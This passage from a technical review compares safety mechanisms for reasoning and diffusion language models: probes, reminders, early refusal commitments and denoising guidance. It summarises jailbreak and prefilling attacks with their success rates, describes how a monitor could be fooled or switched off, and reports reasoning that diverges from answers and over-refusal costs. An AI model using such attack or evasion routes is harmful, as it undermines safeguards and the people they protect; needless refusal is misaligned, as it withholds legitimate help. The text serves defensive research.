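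The suppression figures are limited evidence of safety. Ordinary DPO already made later unsafe tokens far less likely, yet prefilling still succeeded 34% to 60% of the time. The figures cover only the exact words of stored replies, and a model can give the same information in different words.

Needless refusals on XSTest stayed at or below 0.3% for Llama and Qwen3 and fell from 1.6% to 1.1% for Yi. MMLU accuracy dropped by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues started from models that others had modified to remove their built-in refusals, which may help explain why needless refusals were so rare. When they applied the method to the original models, safety on harmful requests stayed the same or improved slightly, but those models already gave few harmful replies.

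### Asking the model again partway through

In Any-Depth Alignment, Zhang and colleagues insert the *assistant header* again during generation, without changing the model's weights. The header is a short marker that chat software places between the user's message and the reply. Models learn to refuse immediately after it, so their safety training works best there.

In the first version, called rethinking, the system pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens. It copies the current state, adds the header and lets the copy generate up to 20 tokens. If the copy refuses, the system stops the real reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the reply. This method needs no training, but its effectiveness is limited by the model's existing tendency to refuse.

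The second version uses a linear probe on the activations at the inserted header to detect whether the reply is harmful. The team trained the probe on harmful and harmless conversations, sampling activations every 25 tokens, and it was over 99.5% accurate on held-out examples. The signal at the last ordinary token was weaker and became less clear as the reply grew longer, while the signal at the header became clearer.

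The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. The refusal rates are ranges across four sets of harmful requests.

| Safeguard | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | Safe XSTest questions refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47–61% | 12.8% |
| Header with rethinking | 79–94% | 6.2% |
| Header with probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The last two over-refusal figures count only what the checks flag. Users would still encounter the original model's own refusals, so the probe adds at most 0.4 points to the 14.0% over-refusal rate rather than reducing it to 0.4%. For recovery training, the table shows a slight drop in over-refusal, but the text describes a substantial increase.

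Checking with the probe every 25 tokens cut the average success rate of four kinds of prompt attack on Gemma 2 from over 50% to 2%. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the probe still detected more than 99% of 100-token prefills. Each check took about 25 milliseconds because it reused the key and value vectors already stored for the reply.

These results are strong, but the prompt attacks targeted the model's replies, not the probe. An attacker who knew about the probe could look for harmful text that it rates as harmless. If the service streams its output, harmful text can also reach the user between checks. The probe needs access to the model's activations. Anyone running an open model on their own computer can turn the probe off.

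### How much a few tokens can do

Concentrating protection on the opening of a reply can also help a model resist harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, mostly by changing the first few tokens. They then penalised changes from the original model's probabilities, heavily for the first five tokens and lightly after that. In their main test, the same attack produced harmful answers 88.9% of the time without the penalty and 4.6% with it. Ordinary fine-tuning still worked, although the penalty reduced Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%. Only a provider that controls the fine-tuning can impose such a penalty.

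In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) selected 50 vocabulary items, including "I", "cannot" and "but", that an aligned model favours more than its base model does. Making these items more likely throughout the reply cut attack success on Qwen2.5 7B from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random items had almost no effect. But blocking the 50 items raised attack success only to 41.5%, so the model evidently had other ways to avoid harmful answers. Because the change applied at every position, the test shows the influence of a few words, not of the first positions. The test also did not measure whether the model began refusing harmless requests.

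### Replacing the refusal with a decision

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHALLOWDEFEND* that a developer should exploit shallow alignment instead of trying to remove it, because if the first words determine the rest of the reply, they are the best place to intervene. ShallowDefend has the model write an assessment of what the user really wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its answer.

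It targets attacks spread over several messages, each of which may look harmless. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final turn. In the simpler version, the model earns a reward of 1 if its decision matches the known nature of the conversation and an answer follows, and 0 otherwise. A program can check this without another model to judge the answer. The table shows the results for this version, with safety averaged over five sets of multi-turn attacks.

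| Model | Safe replies, all attacks | Safe replies, human-written attacks | Safe XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| With the format only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% |
| With ShallowDefend training | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| With the format only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% |
| With ShallowDefend training | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |

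Average attack success fell to 9.6% on Llama and 6.6% on Qwen3, but human-written attacks still succeeded 41.5% and 24.8% of the time. Needless refusals doubled on Llama and more than tripled on Qwen3, which makes it hard to accept Ma and colleagues' description of the loss of helpfulness as modest. On XSB, another test of over-refusal, both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests. Of the six competing methods tested, only MTSA on Qwen3 did worse than ShallowDefend on both safety and over-refusal, giving fewer safe replies (84.8%) and refusing more of the safe XSTest questions (38.4%). The others refused fewer of those questions than ShallowDefend did.

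The decision matters more than the assessment. A version trained without the decision line was less safe against human-written attacks than the original model. Removing the assessment did much less harm. In another test, the team wrote the decision for the models. Forcing "refuse" made even the untrained models completely safe, and forcing "comply" made them much less safe. The trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones after a forced "comply", so training had also changed how they answered.

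### One early decision or repeated checks

When Ma and colleagues forced a decision to refuse and then added the start of a harmful answer, the remaining protection weakened as the added text grew longer. It weakened gradually in the trained Llama model, but the trained Qwen3 model eventually did little better than the untrained one. Ma and colleagues call the defence "shallow by construction" and exclude attackers who can write part of the reply. That exclusion is reasonable for a service that accepts only user messages, but not for one that allows prefilling or for a model whose weights are public.

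Even without prefilling, if a safeguard acts only on the opening of a reply and the model wrongly starts to comply, nothing later is designed to correct it. The opening also provides the least evidence of whether the reply will be harmful, even though the first tokens influence the reply most. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations were hard to distinguish using activations from just after the prompt, and became easier to distinguish as the reply developed.

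The two approaches could be combined, with the model making an explicit decision at the start and a probe checking the reply at intervals afterwards. If the decision missed 10% of attacks and the probe missed 5% of those, 0.5% of all attacks would succeed. Neither team tested this combination, and the probe might miss far more than 5%. A request disguised well enough to fool the model at the start may also lead to an answer whose harm is hard to recognise.

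## Where reasoning models decide to refuse

ShallowDefend makes a model write a brief assessment before it decides whether to refuse. Reasoning models do something similar for every request, writing a much longer *chain of thought*, often many paragraphs, before they answer. An ordinary chatbot has to choose between refusing and helping as its reply begins, which is partly why its safety training can be so shallow. A reasoning model could decide at the end of the prompt, at a particular sentence in its reasoning, or only when it begins the answer.

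Two studies seem to disagree about whether a reasoning model's refusal is determined before or during its reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) found that the reasoning affects whether a model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that a probe can usually predict the outcome before any reasoning appears.

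### Fixing the reasoning and repeating the answer

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open models. DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, and Qwen3-8B, learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught to reason about safety policies. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five test sets, then added 500 more borderline ones for this experiment because some models refused so often.

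For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance). If one chain led only to refusals and another only to full compliance, the standard deviation of the scores would be 0.5 across both chains combined and zero within each. The table gives the average standard deviations.

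| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages probably overstate the influence of the reasoning, because a standard deviation computed from five answers tends to be smaller than one computed from 25, especially when one outcome is rare. If a model complied at random 10% of the time, whatever its reasoning, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.28 for 25 answers and 0.17 for five, which is proportionally the same drop as Qwen3-8B's.

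The better evidence comes from prompts where all answers from the same reasoning chain agreed, but different chains led to opposite outcomes. If every answer were a separate coin toss, each of the five chains would produce five matching answers on only about one prompt in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 such prompts for each of the two models they examined further.

### Resampling one sentence at a time

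To find where in the reasoning these outcomes become fixed, the team used a text version of the forward-reverse experiment. They kept the first sentence of a chain of thought, had the model write the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times, and scored the results. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The outcome is fixed once the ten answers agree.

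The experiment used 32 prompts per model, chosen because the answers clearly depended on the reasoning. For each prompt, the scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 on average within a chain. With all-or-nothing scores, an overall standard deviation of at least 0.43 means that at least about a quarter of the answers received each score.

In the distilled Llama model, disagreement fell sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole chain.

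The team then had the Llama model continue opening sentences from its own reasoning, 15 times each. Openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. For one prompt, the average score was 0.98 after one such opening and 0.00 after another. Other openings left the outcome undecided. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, perhaps because both models learned from DeepSeek-R1.

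This looks much like shallow alignment, but at the start of the reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a student model that imitates a teacher's text may learn the form of deliberation without much of its function. But GPT-OSS-20B is also larger than the Llama model, so the comparison can't show that distillation is the cause.

### More than one refusal direction

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed two refusal directions for each model, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations during the reasoning. The two generally had low cosine similarity, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal.

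Removing either direction made all four models comply more with harmful requests, but the effect was less reliable than earlier work had found for ordinary chatbots. It also damaged the models, and removing the direction taken from the reasoning typically cut scores on three difficult reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of their original value.

A safeguard would strengthen refusal rather than remove it, which might cause different damage. Still, a developer who steers a reasoning model along a single direction should expect weaker control than in a chatbot, and should test the model's performance in mathematics and science as well as its safety.

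### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues also studied Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, along with Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 6,750 harmless prompts of kinds that models often refuse. Each model responded once to each prompt, and four classifiers voted on whether the answer was a refusal. The team trained a linear probe to predict the vote from the last layer's activation at the first reasoning token.

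The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing gives 0.5. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on refused and answered prompts, was 76% to 88%. A probe given only the word the model had generated did little better than chance, so the signal was in the activation, not the text.

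Most of this signal appears late in the prompt. Probes at 20 positions predicted the outcome poorly until the last few, where they improved sharply.

But an outcome may not be fixed just because a probe can predict it. A probe could predict refusals well just by detecting the topic of a request, since models refuse some topics more than others. Ri and colleagues therefore ran three tests of whether the later reasoning matters.

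The researchers first cut chains of thought short and sampled eight answers from each shortened chain. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so an even split scores 1 and complete agreement scores 0. The average was already below 0.2 after only a fifth of the reasoning, and a split of 95 to 5 gives 0.19. This is weaker evidence of an early decision than it looks, because the test compares only answers from the same point in the chain. A chain that led only to refusals after a fifth of the reasoning and only to compliance by the end would score zero both times.

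Switching the reasoning off gives a more direct comparison. Over 32 answers in each mode, the majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts, but a change on up to 30% of prompts is hard to describe as no influence. Reasoning made three of the four models comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse both more often. It did not make any of the models better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

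In the third test, the team looked for places where the reasoning swung between refusing and complying. Between 15% and 34% of chains contained at least one such swing. The team sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each swing, and for 71% to 92% of swings found no statistically significant change in how many refused or complied. About three quarters of the swings came when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome. When the answers did change significantly, they nearly always shifted in the same direction as the reasoning.

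### Predictable on average, open at the border

The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose the prompt alone determines the outcome for 90% of requests, and the other 10% are equally likely to go either way until the reasoning settles them. The best possible probe at the end of the prompt would still be right 95% of the time. Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled sentences only for prompts of the second kind, which their own averages suggest are uncommon, particularly in GPT-OSS-20B, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts.

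When a model refuses a prompt on some runs and answers it on others, a probe at the end of the prompt can't predict the individual runs. The model's activations there are identical every time it processes the prompt, so they can contain the odds of a refusal but not the result of a particular run, which depends on the tokens sampled afterwards. Ri and colleagues trained their probe on one response per prompt, so we can learn little about these cases from its accuracy.

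The methods also differ. Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model write new reasoning after each cut, so the outcome could still change. Ri and colleagues appear to have sampled answers directly from the shortened chains, which would make the outcome look settled earlier.

Split prompts matter disproportionately for safety because an attacker can reword a request until the model sometimes complies, then keep trying. For such a prompt, the model's state at the end of the prompt is at best a warning, so the safeguard has to act on the reasoning or the answer.

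### Acting before or at the start of the reasoning

For most requests, though, a monitor at the end of the prompt could give useful information before the operator pays for any reasoning. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a study of medical language models, found that the model showed signs of safety concern while reading 11 of the 14 harmful requests it later refused. It showed the same signs for six harmful requests that it went on to answer, but for none of 20 harmless ones. The sample is very small, but it suggests that checking whether the model recognises harm might catch requests that would be missed by checking only whether it intends to refuse.

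In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) directly compared two placements for an intervention meant to change the outcome. They trained a single artificial token, a vector that takes the place of a word, to make DeepSeek's two distilled models safer. One version was for the front of the prompt and the other for the start of the reasoning, with the same training data and settings. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

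| Position of the trained token | Distilled Llama 8B | Distilled Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No token | 37.3% | 49.2% |
| Front of the prompt | 41.9% | 64.9% |
| Start of the reasoning | 2.2% | 4.8% |

Yang and colleagues found that activity along refusal directions stayed fairly strong while reasoning models read a harmful prompt, then dropped at the first generated token, where the models nearly always write something like "Okay". Forcing the Llama model to begin with the single word "Safety" cut attack success to 4.5%, which fits the finding that this model often settles the outcome within a sentence. Putting the same token at the front of the prompt was worse than leaving it out.

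Along with the improvement, refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose from 5.2% to 11.6% for the Llama model and from 13.2% to 37.2% for the Qwen model. The token was also less effective against jailbreaks. GCG still succeeded 25.3% of the time against the Llama model and 16.0% against the Qwen model. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks interfere earlier, by stopping the model from recognising the request as harmful.

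### Acting during the reasoning

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used a separate model to score each reasoning step as the main model wrote it. When a step scored as unsafe, the system discarded it and inserted a short reminder to think safely. In one multimodal model, this reduced the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 63.3% to 5.7%, and accuracy on a visual mathematics test barely changed.

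Ghosal and colleagues also limited the reminders to the first few steps. Most of the benefit came within three steps, and then it levelled off, so later reminders were unnecessary in this test. Later reminders might still have worked on their own, but the researchers only tried windows that began at the first step.

Ri and colleagues' comparison suggests that the main drawback is needless refusals, which a mathematics test can't detect. They tested three methods that add text to the reasoning at different points. SafePath puts a reminder at the start. SafeRemind inserts up to three reminders when the model's uncertainty about the next token drops suddenly. PSR pauses every 32 tokens to check whether the text is harmful, and rewrites it if so. Each cell shows the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of harmless prompts refused.

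| Model | No method | SafePath | SafeRemind | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 80.8% / 11.0% | 86.9% / 6.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 32.5% / 44.9% | 38.0% / 43.5% |
| Phi-4 | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 32.7% / 70.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 21.3% / 49.2% | 29.8% / 42.7% |

The reminder at the start blocked the most attacks on three of the four models, though its lead on two of them was tiny. The methods also use different wording, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of position. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method.

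Six training methods had a similar drawback. ThinkSafe, for example, cut attack success on Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised needless refusals from 6.0% to 44.6%. Across nine methods and four models, needless refusals rose in 32 of 36 combinations, and no combination improved both measures. The harmless prompts came from sets designed to provoke refusals, so ordinary users would see fewer needless refusals.

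*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes a possible exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with separate rewards for its reasoning and its answer. On harmful prompts, training rewards the reasoning, up to a cap, for exploring unsafe interpretations, and rewards the answer for being safe. Kim and Kumar report that the model balances safety against needless refusals better than other open models of its size. But its reasoning can contain harmful material, so a service would have to hide it from users.

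### The turn to the answer

A reasoning model can produce a safe chain of thought and still give a harmful answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to track each model's tendency to refuse a harmful prompt. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped at the last few tokens before the answer. Phi and Qwen3's thinking model showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%, though they warn that this can impair other abilities.

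A model can also reason unsafely and then give a safe answer. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the safety of each model's reasoning with that of its answer. On StrongREJECT, the two conflicted in 23.6% of the distilled Llama model's responses and in none of GPT-OSS-20B's. Unsafe reasoning with a safe answer was more common than the reverse. Zhou and colleagues also found that activations separated harmful from harmless prompts more clearly at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning.

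For a model like the distilled Llama, a safeguard therefore has the most influence at the start of the reasoning, but a monitor has better evidence at the point where the model moves from reasoning to its answer. If the monitor finds a problem there, the operator can still withhold the answer, but a service that displays the reasoning may already have shown the harmful part.

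## Language models that generate by denoising

In a model that writes from left to right, the first words of a reply are also the first words it generates. The evidence on shallow alignment therefore can't show whether those words matter because they come first in the text or because the model generates them early. Diffusion language models can generate words in any order, so researchers can test the two explanations separately. Two teams have tried, and they seem to disagree about which part of the reply to protect.

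### How masked diffusion works

Most of this research uses LLaDA and Dream, the models from the fact-editing experiments. Both are *masked* diffusion models, which start the reply as a row of blanks, say 128 of them. At each denoising step, the model reads the prompt and the whole row and predicts a probability distribution for every blank at once. The sampler then *commits* some positions, replacing each blank with a token that normally stays for good, and leaves the rest for later steps. With 128 positions and 32 steps, it commits four per step on average.

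A denoising model predicts each blank from the text on both sides of it, so a phrase near the end of a reply can influence the words before it, which cannot happen in a left-to-right model. Designers of a safeguard also have to choose both a denoising step and a token position. For example, the safeguard could fix token 90 at the first step or leave token 1 open until the last.

These models can generate tokens in any order, but in ordinary use they work roughly from left to right. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, recorded where LLaDA placed new tokens at each step on 50 prompts. The average position rose almost in a straight line from the first step to the last. Dream and a third model, MMaDA, also followed a roughly left-to-right order. Because the time at which a token is generated is so closely linked to its position, an experiment has to separate the two deliberately.

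### Training the middle of the reply to refuse

Xie and colleagues fixed a phrase in LLaDA's reply before denoising began and let the model fill in the rest. They used 100 harmful questions and placed the phrase at the 1st, 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th token. Later positions produced more harmful replies, as scored by GPT-4.1. After a compliant opening, the model often went back to refusing, but a phrase in the middle could lead it to answer even when the reply had opened with a refusal.

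They also argue that attackers can hardly control the middle of a reply. The GCG attack produced a chosen phrase at the start of the reply 33% of the time, but at the 30th token only 2% of the time. This applies only when users control just the prompt. DIJA and PAD, two attacks designed for diffusion language models, exploit these models' ability to fill in blanks around fixed text.

Their safeguard, MOSA (Middle-Token Safety Alignment), trains the model to place a refusal somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. Each training step takes one safe sentence s⁺ and one harmful sentence s⁻, slides each along that stretch, and finds where the model rates it most likely:

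reward = max over k of log p(s⁺ at k) − max over k of log p(s⁻ at k)

A penalty limits how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. Every safe sentence ends with a token that stops the reply, so even if the reply begins by complying with a harmful request, little harmful text can follow.

Training on 3,000 harmful questions took about 12 minutes. For comparison, the team trained a second model the same way but rewarded refusals at the start. The table shows attack success averaged over eight kinds of jailbreak, as scored by the team's own judge. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

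| LLaDA version | AdvBench attacks | HarmBench attacks | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.3% | 73.9% | 69.8 | 66.4 | 32.8 |
| Trained at the start | 29.6% | 29.9% | 67.4 | 68.2 | 29.6 |
| MOSA | 6.8% | 8.2% | 68.3 | 65.9 | 30.4 |

This is the best evidence for intervening in the middle, because the two trained models were meant to differ only in position. It also fits the results on recovery training, which likewise teaches a model to refuse after a bad start. When an attack got a compliant opening from MOSA, the refusal usually appeared a little later and the rest of the response became incoherent.

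Xie and colleagues redirected three of the attacks at the middle tokens, and their success rate stayed about the same, between 3.8% and 5.1%. By the standard described earlier, an adaptive attack that does no better than an ordinary one may be a poor attack. The paper's capability tests also don't measure needless refusals, which matter because all the training questions were harmful.

### Committing refusals early

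*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found signs of refusal concentrated in early denoising steps and early token positions. When LLaDA and Dream processed harmful prompts, "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction within the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions.

They then repeated the fixed-phrase test with the same wording at every position, giving base models a refusal and their aligned versions a phrase that agreed to help. The table shows the share of StrongREJECT requests that produced unsafe replies, by how far into a 128-token reply the phrase began.

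| Model and phrase | No phrase | 1% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA aligned, compliant | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream aligned, compliant | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The refusal and the compliant phrase both had the most effect at the start of the reply. A refusal three quarters of the way through still halved LLaDA's unsafe replies, so a committed phrase can strongly influence the text around it. Wang and colleagues conclude that early commitments matter wherever they appear in the reply, and they call this *shallow-step alignment*. But the phrase was always in place before the first step, so this test can't show whether the timing of a commitment matters. A compliant phrase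 near the end also leaves little room for harmful text after it.

A second test did vary when the intervention happened. At one chosen step between the 1st and the 64th, the researchers checked whether "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction at any blank, and if so, committed that word there. On 100 mixed prompts, this helped the base models in the first few steps and did little after the eighth. The intervention changes nothing if neither word is the top prediction at any blank, which probably happens more often as the blanks run out. The remaining blanks also tend to be later in the reply. Some of the apparent effect of timing may therefore come from intervening less often and at later positions.

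The team also asked why models that show early signs of refusal still give unsafe answers. Refusal words were the top prediction somewhere in the first 16 positions in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, but the model committed them in only 4%. These predictions lasted about 7 steps on average in unsafe replies and 21 in safe ones. The 98% is less striking than it sounds, because LLaDA's list of refusal words includes "but", "information" and "provide". The team removed words that were also common in replies to harmless prompts, but those prompts were programming problems, and such words are probably rare in the answers.

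Their safeguard, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), needs no training. In the first eight steps, it looks at the first eight positions and commits the likeliest refusal word at a blank if, for three steps in a row:

- refusal words together have at least a small minimum probability, about 0.6% for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream
- that total exceeds the total for compliant words such as "Sure" by at least 0.1 percentage points
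- a refusal word is among the ten likeliest tokens.

It makes at most two such commitments per reply. The table gives attack success rates, judged by Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and accuracy on GSM8K and on AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic.

| Model | HarmBench | HarmBench with DIJA | StrongREJECT with DIJA | GSM8K | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 28.8% | 40.5% | 8.6% | 54.7% | 82.3% |
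| LLaDA with RAEC | 23.3% | 34.0% | 6.7% | 54.4% | 82.2% |
| Dream | 10.0% | 26.5% | 3.8% | 29.3% | 87.8% |
| Dream with RAEC | 5.3% | 12.8% | 1.0% | 29.1% | 87.3% |

RAEC roughly halved attack success on HarmBench for Dream but helped LLaDA much less. On LLaDA, it reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt after each reply, from 48% to 36%. Neither accuracy test includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. A rule that can commit "sorry" at a probability of 1% or 2% would be most likely to cause needless refusals on those requests.

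The smaller differences may be noise. RAEC waits for three consecutive steps before acting, so it should never act with a two-step window. Yet on one set of 100 DIJA attack requests, Wang and colleagues report that 5% succeeded with a two-step window and 8% with ordinary decoding, a difference of three replies. Either the test used other settings, or chance can produce a difference as large as the two-point improvement RAEC showed on that set with its usual window.

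### Do the two studies conflict?

The fixed-phrase tests appear to conflict. Both used the aligned version of LLaDA, but the start of the reply was the least vulnerable place in one test and the most vulnerable in the other.

The choice of phrases probably explains much of this. Xie and colleagues put a phrase of agreement at the first token and phrases from the middle of a set of instructions everywhere else, so their comparison of the start with the middle changes the wording as well as the position. Wang and colleagues used one phrase that combined agreement to help with an introduction to a list of steps. This may be why LLaDA went back to refusing after the opening in the first study and almost never did in the second. Wording does not explain why harm kept rising between the 40th and 160th tokens in the first study. The studies also used different questions and judges, and GPT-4.1's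 harm severity score may treat a partial answer differently from a classifier that only separates safe from unsafe.

A developer could use both safeguards, because MOSA changes what the model has learned to write after its opening, while RAEC changes which of its existing predictions the model keeps during the first few steps. Their attack success rates are not comparable, because the teams used different attacks and judges.

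Neither study separates the effect of the denoising step from the effect of position. RAEC is limited to early steps and leading positions together, and MOSA specifies a position but not when the model fills it. A direct test would commit the same refusal at every combination of step and position, using the same set of prompts, including harmless requests.

### Pushing away from unsafe text

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, adapted Safe Denoiser, the image method related to Safety-Guided Flow. Their version, SAD, steers the predictions away from a set of unsafe example texts. Suppose that, given the tokens committed so far, there is a probability π that the finished text will be unsafe. The model's prediction p for a blank is then a mixture:

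p = (1 − π)·p_safe + π·p_unsafe

Solving for the safe part gives

p_safe = p + [π/(1 − π)]·(p − p_unsafe)

If a word has a probability of 30% overall and 60% in unsafe texts, and π is 20%, its probability in safe texts is 0.30 + 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.60), or 22.5%.

Nobody knows p_unsafe or π exactly, so SAD estimates p_unsafe by averaging the example texts position by position, giving more weight to those that agree with the committed tokens. It replaces π/(1 − π) with a constant η times the average agreement. In practice, SAD also applies the correction to log-probabilities, which keeps the result a valid distribution. Yusuf and colleagues say that, because of these approximations, SAD does not certify safety.

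At the first step, every position is blank and all the examples fit equally well, so SAD pushes away from words that are common at each position across the examples. This is as crude as the early push in Safety-Guided Flow.

SAD acts only at the start of the run. With guidance in the first quarter of the steps, the share of toxic prompts that led to unsafe text fell from 38.4% to 32.6% in MDLM, a smaller masked model, and from 19.8% to 14.8% in LLaDA's base version. The example texts in these tests came from the same dataset as the prompts, and examples from other datasets helped less. On harmless prompts, the similarity between MDLM's output and reference texts hardly changed.

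In tests of different guidance windows and strengths, guiding the first quarter of the run worked best. Longer windows reduced quality without making the text safer, and windows after the first quarter had little effect on quality or safety. Guiding 64 of LLaDA's 256 steps slowed generation by 18%, and guiding 192 slowed it by 37%.

However, SAD's formula weakens the push as the run proceeds. The agreement score starts near 1 and drops sharply with every committed token that differs from an example. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the score is about 0.04 when the model has committed a quarter of the reply and none of it matches. At the same η, a late window therefore gets a far weaker push than an early one, which could by itself explain why late windows had so little effect.

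The best window for guidance also depended on the goal. When SAD was used to stop MDLM from copying its training text, guiding the first 75% of the run worked better than guiding only the first half. This may be because the exact wording of a reply can still change after its general direction is set.

### Guiding only the risky positions

SAD corrects every blank in its window, including those that were going to be harmless. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, tried to limit this side effect with SADDER, which first scores each blank using the model's activations. At a chosen layer, they average the activations over harmful responses and over safe ones, then take the midpoint m between the averages and the direction v from safe to harmful. The score for a position with activation h is

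s = (h − m)·v

It is positive when h is closer to the harmful average. SADDER applies SAD's correction only at those positions.

It can preserve quality on harmless text, but it doesn't reduce computation, since both methods ran the model 32 times per reply. The table gives the share of unsafe continuations on two sets of prompts, and the perplexity of continuations of harmless prompts, where lower is more fluent.

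| Base model and prompts | Unsafe: no guidance | SAD | SADDER | Perplexity: no guidance | SAD | SADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, RealToxicityPrompts | 38.6% | 32.4% | 29.4% | 17.5 | 30.0 | 18.4 |
| LLaDA, BeaverTails | 38.6% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 17.5 | 47.1 | 27.8 |
| Dream, RealToxicityPrompts | 46.8% | 33.4% | 35.9% | 15.5 | 23.3 | 18.1 |
| Dream, BeaverTails | 38.7% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 15.5 | 23.0 | 20.0 |

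SADDER looks best in the first row, but it used an η of 100 there while SAD used 3,000, so the lower strength probably accounts for some of the better fluency. In the other three rows, both methods used the same strengths and windows, and SADDER had better quality but was less safe than SAD. The tradeoff was poor for Dream on BeaverTails, where SADDER lost most of SAD's safety benefit.

The team also steered the same number of positions chosen at random. SADDER was clearly safer than random selection only for LLaDA on RealToxicityPrompts, by 3.3 percentage points. For Dream on BeaverTails, it was 3.4 points less safe, and the other two comparisons were inconclusive. Correcting fewer positions may therefore matter more than identifying the risky ones.

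These experiments also weaken the case for stopping at the first quarter of the run. The team chose SAD's window by the lowest unsafe rate on separate development prompts, and in three of the four cases that window was the first half.

Results against jailbreaks were less encouraging. In the original SAD experiments, guidance cut the success rate of PAD attacks on LLaDA's aligned version from 45.6% to 29.6%. In the SADDER experiments, which used different requests and example texts, PAD succeeded 58.7% of the time without guidance, 63.3% with SAD and 57.7% with SADDER. DIJA succeeded about 78% of the time in all three conditions. Llama Guard 3 judged 82% of the unguided DIJA replies unsafe, twice its rate for LLaDA in the RAEC tests on HarmBench, so the RAEC tests may have used a weaker version of the attack.

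SADDER reduced Dream's needless refusals from 55.5% to 41.1% of XSTest's safe questions. A version that first applied SAD to every blank and then only to selected positions cut them to 17.9%, but it also gave harmful replies to 6.9% of XSTest's unsafe questions, up from none.

### How far the image results carry over

The text results resemble those for Safety-Guided Flow, which blocked most nudity when it acted during the first 20% or 40% of the run. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because the methods share an author and derive from the same earlier method. Separate work on steering diffusion language models also found that early steps had far more influence than late ones.

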